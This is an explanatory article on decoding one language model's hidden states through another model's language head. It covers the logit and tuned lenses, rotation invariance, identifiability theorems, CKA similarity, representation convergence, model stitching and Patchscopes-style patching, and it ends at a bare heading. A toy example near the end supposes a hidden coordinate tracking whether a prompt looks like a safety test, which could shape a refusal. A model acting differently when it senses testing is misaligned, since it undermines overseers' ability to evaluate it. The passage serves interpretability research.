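# Decoding one model's representations with a different model's language head

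## What it means to read one model through another's vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Internally, it represents text as vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have several ways of turning these vectors into words. One of them, cross-model decoding, converts a vector from one language model into a form that a different language model can use, and uses the second model to produce the words. The worry is that the words then come from a model other than the one under study.

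### From text to vectors and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens it can handle make up its vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the multilingual model BLOOM has more than 250,000. The embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers per token, and the model looks up each token's row to get the vector it starts from. The length of that vector is the model's width (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), which stays the same from layer to layer.

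The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at its own position and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result to what was already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the hidden state at the first layer as holding little more than the identity of the current token, and the one at the last layer as containing the prediction of the next token.

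The language head gets that prediction out. It is a matrix, written $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying each row with the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one score per token, called a logit. (A normalization step rescales the hidden state first, which will matter later.) The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

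With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Reading a model with its own head

Since every layer has the same width, the head will accept a hidden state from any layer. The logit lens does exactly this: it skips the remaining layers and applies the head early. The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that addition to zero:

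$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The technique dates from 2020. On GPT-2 it worked well, and the predictions from successive layers converged fairly steadily on the model's actual answer.

The logit lens was much less dependable on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-scoring token was often just the input token. The lens was also biased towards some words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

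Part of the trouble is drift: one feature of the text may have different coordinates in an early layer and in a late one. Belrose and colleagues corrected for this with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer, and called the result the tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They froze the model and adjusted only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, which they called a translator, until the resulting probabilities matched the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible. A translator trained to predict the correct next word could learn regularities of language that the model itself had missed, but training it to match the model's output doesn't reward this. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Translators fitted on LLaMA 13B also worked on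 Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with predictions worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens works everywhere. *LatentLens* (2026) compared them on language models that take images as input. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of image encoder and language model and did worse for the other three. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a matrix that is calculated rather than fitted. The matrix describes how a small change to $h_\ell$ shifts the final hidden states, averaged over a thousand prompts, and it replaces all the later layers. The readings from roughly the first third of the layers are still mostly noise.

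A hidden state can need translating before its own model's head gives a sensible reading, and it needs translating far more when the head comes from a different model.

### Why a second model's head cannot take the raw vector

The multiplication is often undefined, because a head with rows of 4,096 entries cannot multiply a vector with 1,600 entries. Even if the widths match, the two models' coordinates still differ, and we can see why in a toy model with a width of two.

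If a model's hidden state is (3, 1) and its head's rows are (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 2) for "dog", the scores are 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Rotating the hidden state and both rows by ninety degrees, so that each pair (x, y) becomes (−y, x), gives a hidden state of (−1, 3), a "cat" row of (0, 2) and a "dog" row of (−2, 0). The scores are still 6 and 2, so the rotation can't be detected from the output alone. But applying the old head to the new hidden state gives "cat" −2 and "dog" 6, which wrongly favors "dog", and by a wider margin than the correct scores favor "cat".

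The same holds for a whole network. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved it as a theorem, which they needed for compressing models. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths, so that $Q^\top Q = I$ (this includes mirror images). Replace every hidden state $h$ by $Qh$. To do so, multiply the embeddings by $Q$, along with every matrix that writes into the residual stream, and give every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream, the language head included, the counter-rotation $WQ^\top$. Each reader then computes

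$$WQ^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(Qh) = WQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

which is what it computed before. All of the model's outputs stay the same, and all of its hidden states are different.

The first equality, where $Q$ moves outside the normalization, needs care. Without normalization the argument would work for any invertible matrix. RMSNorm, a common design, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector doesn't change that size, so a rotation can move outside RMSNorm, but a stretch generally can't. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain after normalizing, which would break the equality, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these gains can be absorbed into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in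 which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

The repair fails for models that normalize a layer's output and apply gains to it just before adding it to the stream. There is no weight matrix between the gains and the stream to absorb them, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a general rotation does change such a model's function. But reordering the coordinates, along with their gains, still leaves the function unchanged in any of these designs, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in another.

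In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model of about 200 million parameters with an RMSNorm-style normalization, applied a random rotation to its weights, and measured the loss again. The changes from the baseline loss of about 3.02 were tiny, much smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

Their paper also found that trained models favour some coordinates, although in theory none is special. In a typical layer of their standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. It found no favoured coordinates in models trained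 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does no such scaling. The effect is probably of little help for cross-model decoding, because coordinates that reach extreme values in both models don't necessarily carry the same information.

The rotated twin is also the best case for translation. The two models behave identically, and although the original head decodes the twin's hidden states incorrectly, applying a single matrix, $Q^\top$, to those states corrects this completely. This is a good reason to try a linear or affine map first, but such a map may not work for two models that different teams trained on different data, because they are not rotated copies of each other.

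### Source model, translation, decoder model

Every method of cross-model decoding has the same three parts. A source model processes some text and yields a hidden state $h$ of width $d$. A translation $f$ converts it into a vector, or several vectors, of the width $d^*$ that the decoder model uses. The decoder model then produces words. In the simplest version it contributes only its head:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{norm}^{\mathrm{dec}}(f(h))\big)$$

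The result is a probability for each token in the decoder's vocabulary. More ambitious versions insert the translated vector earlier in the decoder and run the remaining layers on it to generate whole sentences. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) puts both kinds into one framework, with the logit lens and the tuned lens as the special cases where the source and the decoder are the same model.

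The meaning of "target" varies between papers. For Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the target model is the one that produces the words. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) likewise uses the term for the model that supplies the head. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the target is the model under study. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word both ways. Its target layer belongs to the model that writes the explanation, and its target feature is the feature being explained. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) calls its two models the donor and the decoder.

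Why bring in a second model at all, when the first has a head of its own? One reason is fluency. A small model may encode something in its activations that it is too weak to describe, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues got more expressive descriptions of Vicuna 7B's activations by having Vicuna 13B write them. (Those two are close relatives, which makes the translation easier than it would be for strangers.)

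Another reason is to save compute. Training a model to describe activations takes a lot of it, and without a translation one would have to repeat the training for every model under study. Meng and colleagues trained their describing models on 12,000 to 48,000 examples, each pairing a direction in activation space with a written explanation. They could then reuse one of these models for another source model by fitting only an affine map on ordinary unlabelled text. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a 4-billion-parameter decoder replaces a 12-billion-parameter model that would otherwise describe its own activations. This reduces the two stages of training from 7.1 and 26.5 GPU-hours per pass through the data to 2.7 and 11.6, though the fit is slightly worse.

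Some source models have no vocabulary of their own through which to read their representations. An image encoder, for example, turns pictures into vectors and has no language head. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) trains a single linear layer that maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of a language model, which then writes captions.

### Two separate claims

When a decoder model produces sensible words from a translated vector, saying that the source model "had that in mind" combines two claims that need different evidence.

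The translation claim is that, for this pair of models and this layer, some fairly simple map $f$ lets the decoder produce good output. The map has to be fairly simple because a large enough $f$ would itself be a language model and could produce good output on its own. One can test the claim by measuring accuracy or text quality. Gorbett and Jana did so for 34 pairs of models and got coherent text from only some of them. They found the compatibility only in the last one or two layers and interpreted it as a fact about output spaces, which doesn't show that the models reason alike. For some purposes, the translation claim is enough. In *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026), agents built on different models pass hidden states to each other through learned mappings, which only need to give the receiving agent something it can use.

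The reporting claim is that the words convey information about the source model in particular. Li and colleagues make this precise with the notion of privileged information, which a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internals but not from its input or by prompting it. Suppose the source model processes a sentence about a woman called Alice, and a researcher asks the decoder which country she comes from. The source's layers may have retrieved the country, so that the hidden state contained it. Or the hidden state may have contained little more than the sentence, which the decoder recovered before supplying the country from its own training. The decoder gives the same answer in both cases, but the researcher learns something new about the source only in the first. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues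 had already cautioned that the layers after the point of insertion can add information.

The way researchers fit the translation can make this worse. Meng and colleagues run the same text through both models and train the affine map to turn the source's vector into the vector that the decoder's own layers computed for that text. This objective treats anything peculiar to the source model as error. If the fit were perfect, the map would always return what the decoder would have computed by itself, which would support the translation claim as strongly as possible but seriously undermine the reporting claim. In practice the fit is never perfect, and the map has no access to the text, so whatever it passes on about a particular sentence must come from the source's vector. Measures of fit can't show whether that information goes beyond the sentence itself.

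## Judging beforehand whether two models are similar enough

Fitting a translation requires paired activations from both models and fails for many pairs of models, so it would help to know beforehand which pairs are worth trying. A theorem about models that make identical predictions, and many measurements on models that don't, give reason to expect a simple map between models from different companies, even though these models are not rotated copies of each other.

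### When identical predictions force a linear relation

Two models with equal outputs can have different hidden states, as the rotated twin shows. But Roeder and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities, their final hidden states differ only by multiplication by an invertible matrix. Researchers call this linear identifiability.

Write $h(x)$ for the first model's final hidden state on a text $x$, after normalization, and $w_y$ for the row of its language head that belongs to token $y$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the model's predictions follow entirely from the quantities

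$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = (w_y - w_{y_0})\cdot h(x)$$

where $y_0$ is any token we choose to compare the others with. A second model with the same vocabulary, width and probabilities must arrive at the same numbers from its own $w'$ and $h'$. Now pick $d$ tokens (as many as the width) for which the differences $w_y - w_{y_0}$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Stack these differences as the rows of a square matrix $D$, and stack the second model's differences for the same tokens as $D'$. Then $D\,h(x) = D'\,h'(x)$ for every text, and therefore

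$$h(x) = D^{-1}D'\,h'(x)$$

The matrix $D^{-1}D'$ doesn't depend on the text, so it translates every final hidden state of the second model into one of the first.

The proof needs $d$ such tokens, and the hidden states must span all $d$ dimensions for the matrix to be invertible. These two requirements make up the diversity condition. Without this condition, models can make the same predictions from very different hidden states. For example, if every row of the head ends in zero, the last coordinate of the hidden state has no effect on the predictions. A second model could then have the square of that coordinate, or noise, in its place and still predict the same words.

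Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, extended the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or differ in width. Identical predictions still imply a linear relation, but only between the parts of the hidden states that contribute to the scores, and the rest can differ in any way. They also showed when a linearly readable property, such as whether a text is in English, must be present in all the models that make the same predictions or in none of them. This requires the property to lie within the parts that contribute, so the result does not cover reading a hidden state for something that has no bearing on the next token.

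Real pairs of models don't meet the theorem's conditions in several ways. Independently trained models don't assign exactly the same probabilities. They would if both had perfectly learned the true distribution of the same text, but Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of fixed width may be unable to express that distribution. Softmax also gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, even sequences that never occur in real text. The theorem requires a shared vocabulary, although Marconato and colleagues suspect that a version limited to shared tokens could be proved. Gorbett and Jana add that the guarantee holds only if architecture, training objective and data match. Even then, the theorem gives no bound for models whose predictions are merely close, and it covers only the last hidden state, just before the head.

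Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed a looser claim that isn't confined to the last layer. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, they expect some layer of one to be approximately an affine function of some layer of the other. Their picture is of a universal space of features, in which each text has a position $u(x)$, and each model holds a linear projection of it:

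$$h^{\mathrm{src}}(x) = P_{\mathrm{src}}^\top u(x) + b_{\mathrm{src}}, \qquad h^{\mathrm{dec}}(x) = P_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top u(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Translating a source model's state into a decoder model's state means undoing the source's projection from the universal space, then applying the decoder's. The universal space has more dimensions than either model, so the source's projection discards information that no matrix can restore. The translation is exact only if the decoder's states don't depend on the discarded information.

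Bello and colleagues' evidence for the hypothesis comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. They took the lists for layer 20 of Gemma-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-9B and fitted a single matrix to turn one into the other. With same-sized random matrices as a baseline, they concluded that the lists are approximately linearly related. They also used an affine map to carry steering vectors, directions that push a model towards a certain behaviour, from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B. One vector that made Gemma-2B write about dogs had the same effect on Gemma-9B. But both models belong to the same family, and the hypothesis does not cover models with different tokenizers.

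### Measuring similarity with CKA

Since the theorem doesn't cover real pairs, researchers measure how similar they are. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Run the same $n$ texts through both models, put the resulting vectors into the rows of two matrices, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

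Here $\|M\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $M$. A more intuitive way to get the same number starts with an $n \times n$ table for each model, containing the dot products between its representations of every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. The tables are the same size even if the models have different widths, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

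CKA stays the same when one model's space is rotated, because rotation preserves dot products. It also stays the same when all the model's vectors are multiplied by the same number, because that number cancels out of the formula. A model and a rotated copy of it therefore score exactly 1. Stretching only some directions does change the score, even though an affine map can easily undo it. Suppose one model holds two independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and the other holds the same two but with the first multiplied by ten. An affine map translates perfectly in both directions, but CKA is only about 0.71. A mediocre score is therefore weak evidence that no good translation exists.

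Gorbett and Jana measured CKA between five embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, from OpenAI, Cohere, Google and others, and found values from 0.595 to 0.881. Scores between instruction-tuned language models varied more, and many pairs exceeded 0.5. Gorbett and Jana averaged each language model's final hidden states over all the tokens in a text, so the scores describe whole texts, while a decoder usually has to work from the vector of a single token.

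*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that whether a CKA of 0.5 is high depends on the width of the models and the number of texts. Chance correlations raise the score when there are many coordinates and few samples. Two sets of pure noise with width $d$ and $n$ samples have a CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$, so noise with 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 samples scores about 0.8. Llama-3-8B has that width, and Gorbett and Jana evaluated on 2,000 texts, for which the same formula gives about 0.67. Real activations typically concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than noise does, which lowers this baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the reported similarity is due to chance.

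A corrected version of CKA removes the bias. A newcomer to the field used it in a small study, posted on a forum, of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Across families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia), the best-matching layers scored only around 0.2, though this was clearly above chance. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.91. Similarity across families was highest in the late layers and then fell sharply in the last few. The final layers of the two Llama models still scored 0.89, perhaps because the models share a tokenizer and have similar heads.

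This drop appears to conflict with Gorbett and Jana's results, because their translations worked in the last one or two layers. The two results come from models of different sizes, so they may not conflict, but they are a reason to be cautious about picking a layer by its CKA score. Gorbett and Jana also matched layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way up. They reported a fitting error of about $10^{-12}$ for every pair, but the translated states produced no correct answers when decoded through the other model's head.

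The tiny error more likely reflects how precisely the solver solved its equations than how accurate the maps are. Each map was fitted on 1.55 million token pairs with only about 4,000 weights per output coordinate, so it can't be that accurate unless the relation is exactly linear. The zero correct answers at the middle layers don't rule out a good translation between the two models' middle layers, because a head often gives poor results even on its own model's middle layers, as the logit lens shows.

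### Do capable models converge?

The best-known reason for optimism applies to models in general rather than to one pair. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave. In this analogy, images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so models trained on either would end up with similar representations of that world.

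Their measure compares neighbours. For each sample $i$, find the $k$ samples closest to it in model A, the set $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the corresponding images. They suggested, among other explanations, that each additional task rules out some representations that would have been good enough for fewer tasks, and that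 a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. They also conceded that different sensors can capture different information (touch gives shape but not colour), which may keep models from becoming identical.

Gröger and colleagues tested how much of the trend survives a correction for chance. Larger models are usually wider, which inflates CKA as described above. They are also deeper, and it is common to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. More layers mean more comparisons, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than the highest of a few. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the samples of one model so that captions no longer went with their images, computed all the scores again, and took the maximum as before. Many repetitions show what chance alone produces. They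 set the zero point $\tau$ at the level that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time, and rescaled:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour measure's stayed near 0.85. The neighbour measure has a far lower chance level even before the correction. That level is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, or just under 1 percent for the 10 neighbours and 1,024 samples they used. The distances between neighbours didn't agree across models. Their conclusion, which they named after Aristotle, is that models converge on which samples are close to each other, and that there is little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

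In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model they connected all the samples with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counted how many links the two models had in common. This measure also rose with capability after the correction. When they gave less weight to links whose lengths differed between the models, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. The flattening is more informative than the weakening, some of which was inevitable because at their moderate setting a 10 percent difference in length already reduces a link's weight to almost zero.

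An affine map can translate perfectly between two models that disagree about many distances, because it can stretch and shear a space. But two models can agree about neighbours and still have no such map between them. For example, bending a flat sheet into a half-cylinder preserves every point's neighbours, but no affine map can flatten it again. The debate is also about a trend among pairs of vision and language models. A weak trend there is little evidence for or against decoding Qwen with Llama's head, which depends on those two models.

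Other critics question the idea of a shared representation itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to converge to, and that a representation depends on both the model and the data fed to it. If so, a similarity score for two models may not hold for texts other than those used to measure it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, since both could have picked up the same spurious correlation. It suggests looking at what the representations do in a task.

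### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching is a practical test of this kind. It feeds the output of one network's first layers through a small trainable map into the last layers of the other, then measures how well the hybrid performs. Researchers usually keep the map affine and freeze everything else, so that the map can't solve the task by itself. If the hybrid does well, the first network's representation contains what the second network's remaining layers need, in a form that a simple map can extract.

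Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in 2015. According to Huh and colleagues, their experiments joined a network trained to recognize objects to one trained to recognize places and kept good performance, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues successfully stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, the kind of agreement between tables of dot products that CKA measures. High similarity can therefore be a reason to expect a stitched model to work on a given task.

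Two networks can apparently form a working hybrid without doing the same thing. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) reports an experiment in which Smith and colleagues trained image networks to solve the same task from different visual cues, and stitching them together still worked. For example, if all the apples in a training set are red and all the pears are green, one network could go by colour and another by shape. The map only has to turn the first network's "red" into the second one's "round". The hybrid then classifies these pictures correctly, although it would call a green apple a pear.

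The choice of training goal for the map matters. One can train it so that the hybrid gives the correct label, or the same output as the second network. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider these goals too forgiving, because the map can exploit quirks in how the second network makes its decisions. One can also train the map to reproduce the second network's hidden states where the two networks are joined. They consider this too strict, because it penalizes errors in directions that have little or no effect on the later layers. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises a related problem, which is that a map can succeed without capturing the natural variation in the second network's states, so the stitched vectors may cover only a small part of their normal range.

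Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same hidden state in the first network as a real image does. A second network that relies on other cues will usually respond differently to the two inputs. The researchers then train the map on these artificial inputs, using the second network's own responses to them as the target, and test the hybrid on real images. If the networks rely on different cues, the training signal is misleading and the hybrid does badly. By this test, networks made resistant to adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

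All of these experiments used small image classifiers. The stricter test would need changes to work on language models, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted gradually. But the basic objection still applies. Cross-model decoding is a form of stitching, and a fluent hybrid shows that the source supplies something the decoder can use. The source may still have derived it from different evidence, and may contain much more information than the decoder uses.

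### A near-perfect score with a lost coordinate

A small example shows how much can go missing. Let the source's hidden state have two independent coordinates with mean zero: a topic coordinate $t$ with variance 99 and a private coordinate $v$ with variance 1. The decoder's hidden state consists of $t$ alone. Say that $t$ separates cooking from law, and that $v$ tracks whether the prompt looks like a safety test. With enough samples,

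$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{99^2}{\sqrt{99^2+1^2}\cdot 99} = \frac{99}{\sqrt{99^2+1^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

The best translation is $f(t,v) = t$, which reproduces the decoder's states exactly. A hybrid would perform exactly as well as the decoder alone, since the decoder's later layers do not use $v$. But the source states (3, 1) and (3, −1) both become 3, so the decoder produces the same words for both. The score, the fit and the stitching test do not show that the source states contained $v$.

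CKA doesn't detect the loss because it weights directions by their variance, and $v$ accounts for only 1 percent of the total. $v$ could still matter, because a later layer of the source could multiply it by a large weight and a refusal could depend on it. If $v$ instead has no effect on the next token, the theorem about identical predictions wouldn't cover it either.

The neighbour measure does better here, at least in two dimensions. Among a thousand normally distributed samples, those closest to a given sample differ so little in $t$ that $v$ strongly affects which ones they are, so the two models would share only about 40 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. But in a real model with thousands of coordinates, one small private coordinate hardly changes any distances, so this measure would probably miss it too.

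A high similarity score, corrected for chance, is a good reason to try an affine map and to expect sensible output from the decoder on texts like those used for the measurement. The score may also help in choosing between candidate decoders, although tokenizer overlap is also a strong predictor of how well next-token prediction will work. A high score is not evidence that any particular information in the source survives the translation, or that the two models reached their states in the same way. Information that the decoder also represents, such as the topic, is more likely to survive than information peculiar to the source, which is often what the researcher is looking for.

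A researcher who cares about $v$ has to check for it specifically. One way is to train one small classifier to predict $v$ from the source's hidden states and another to predict it from the translated states. In the example, the first classifier would succeed and the second would do no better than chance, even with a CKA of 0.99995.

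## Choosing where the source vector enters the decoder

A translated vector can enter the decoder just before its language head, between two of its layers, or at the bottom, where word embeddings normally enter. None, some or all of the decoder's layers then process the vector, respectively. The entry point determines whether a researcher gets whole sentences or a ranking of tokens, and how much the decoder can add from its own training.

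### Just before the language head

The simplest option uses only the decoder's head, so only the map needs training. The head applies one normalization and one matrix multiplication, so the decoder can't retrieve any facts about what the vector represents. The decoder affects the result only through its head, which gives similar scores to tokens with similar rows, and through whatever the map learned from the decoder during fitting.

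A prompt would make no difference here, because no layer remains in which the vector could interact with other words. The output is a ranked list of tokens for one position. This list is useful for finding which word the source is about to produce, but word pieces describe a person or an argument poorly. Gorbett and Jana got their longer texts by running the source again after each new token and decoding its next hidden state. Those texts continue the source's input and don't describe any one of its hidden states.

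### In a middle layer

If the vector enters lower down, the decoder can write about it. The researcher gives the decoder its own prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "The largest city in x", and runs the decoder up to some layer $\ell^*$. The translated vector then replaces the hidden state at the placeholder:

$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\,\ell}_i)$$

The vector comes from token position $i$ and layer $\ell$ in the source model and enters the decoder at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$. The decoder then runs its remaining layers and generates text as usual. Information about the source's text can reach the decoder only through this vector.

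*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues), which set out this procedure, mostly used the same model as source and decoder. In one experiment, the prompt was a list of random tokens, each repeated after an arrow, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the inserted vector represents. From layer 10 upwards, this recovered the model's eventual next token more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, by up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. The model's own layers evidently finished the computation better than a matrix that replaces them.

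Another of their prompts gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with the placeholder, so that the model would write the next description. They tried this on Vicuna 13B with the vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector from layer 1 or 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes "Wales" rather than the full name. The vector from layer 5 produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and the vector from layer 6 produced Diana herself, with her birth and death years. As with Alice's country, the later layers may have supplied those years.

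This method needs no fitting within a single model, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) classifies it as an approach that requires no additional training.

### The first cross-model experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated both experiments with a smaller model as the source and a larger model from the same family as the decoder. They paired Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B, and Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B.

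For next-token prediction, they fitted affine maps between the layers of the two models, much as for the tuned lens. They fitted the maps on 10,000 text samples and tested them on 2,000. They measured Precision@1, the share of samples for which the top token after decoding matches the top token in the original output. It reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Scores tended to be higher when the two layers were at corresponding depths, and inserting the vector into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

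These figures are for the best combinations of layers. They are also hard to interpret, because two models from the same family will often predict the same next word from the same information. When the predictions match, we can't tell whether the source model had already computed the word or the decoder computed it from the information in the vector.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored descriptions of 200 very popular and 200 obscure subjects by their word overlap with short descriptions from Wikipedia. Vicuna 13B's advantage in describing the smaller Vicuna's vectors generally held for both groups. The larger Pythia model was worse at this task even on its own vectors, and using it as the decoder helped less. So the quality of the descriptions seems to depend heavily on the decoder. A correct fact also raises the score regardless of which model supplied it.

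Li and colleagues inserted vectors from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B into the first layer of Mistral's Ministral-8B. To their knowledge, they were the first to try this across model families. They asked about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Averaged over the six kinds, Ministral answered correctly about 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when Llama decoded its own vectors in the same way. Both scores are so low that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of changing families.

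Li and colleagues' other comparison is more informative. It used a decoder trained to answer questions about activations, which receives the hidden states of all the source's tokens rather than just one. When Llama decoded Llama's activations, its answers were correct about 64 percent of the time. Ministral's were correct 8 percent of the time, even though it had been trained on Llama's activations. Li and colleagues had not fitted a separate map between the two models, so Ministral had to learn to translate the activations while also learning to answer the questions.

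The choice of layer explains some of the low scores. When Li and colleagues inserted Llama's vectors into each layer of Llama in turn, and counted a question as answered if any of the outputs contained the right answer, the average score rose to 38 percent. This figure also averages over source layers 1 to 15. But this scoring gives the decoder one attempt per layer. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which output is correct, and so has to choose the layer in advance.

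Inserting the vector late has a further drawback. Replacing the placeholder's hidden state at layer 10 leaves its original states in the layers below, and the decoder can still draw on them for every token after the first. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. They had Vicuna 13B describe its own vectors for "Paris Hilton", inserting each vector at the layer it came from. Layers 5 and 6 gave "Socialite and television personality", but layer 7 gave "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Without this problem, inserting the vector late would be a good way to limit what the decoder adds.

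### At the embedding layer

Inserting the translated vector at the embedding layer avoids this contamination because there are no lower layers. The vector replaces a word's embedding, and all the decoder's layers process it. This vector is called a soft token because it sits where a word would but needn't match any word in the vocabulary. One source vector can also become several soft tokens.

Training the map is harder when the source vector enters at the embedding layer. For a middle layer, one can run the same text through both models and fit the map to pairs of hidden states. At the embedding layer, a source vector has no natural counterpart, because the decoder's embedding of a token contains only that token's identity, while the source's hidden state may summarize a whole sentence. Researchers therefore train the map through the decoder. They feed in the soft tokens, compute the probability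 the decoder assigns to a target text, and adjust the map to raise that probability. This requires a suitable target text for every vector, and the choice of texts affects what the decoder will write about.

The decoder can stay frozen while only the map is trained. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* starts this way, training the map so that the decoder reproduces the source model's input, and later trains part of the decoder as well.

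### Sources without a vocabulary

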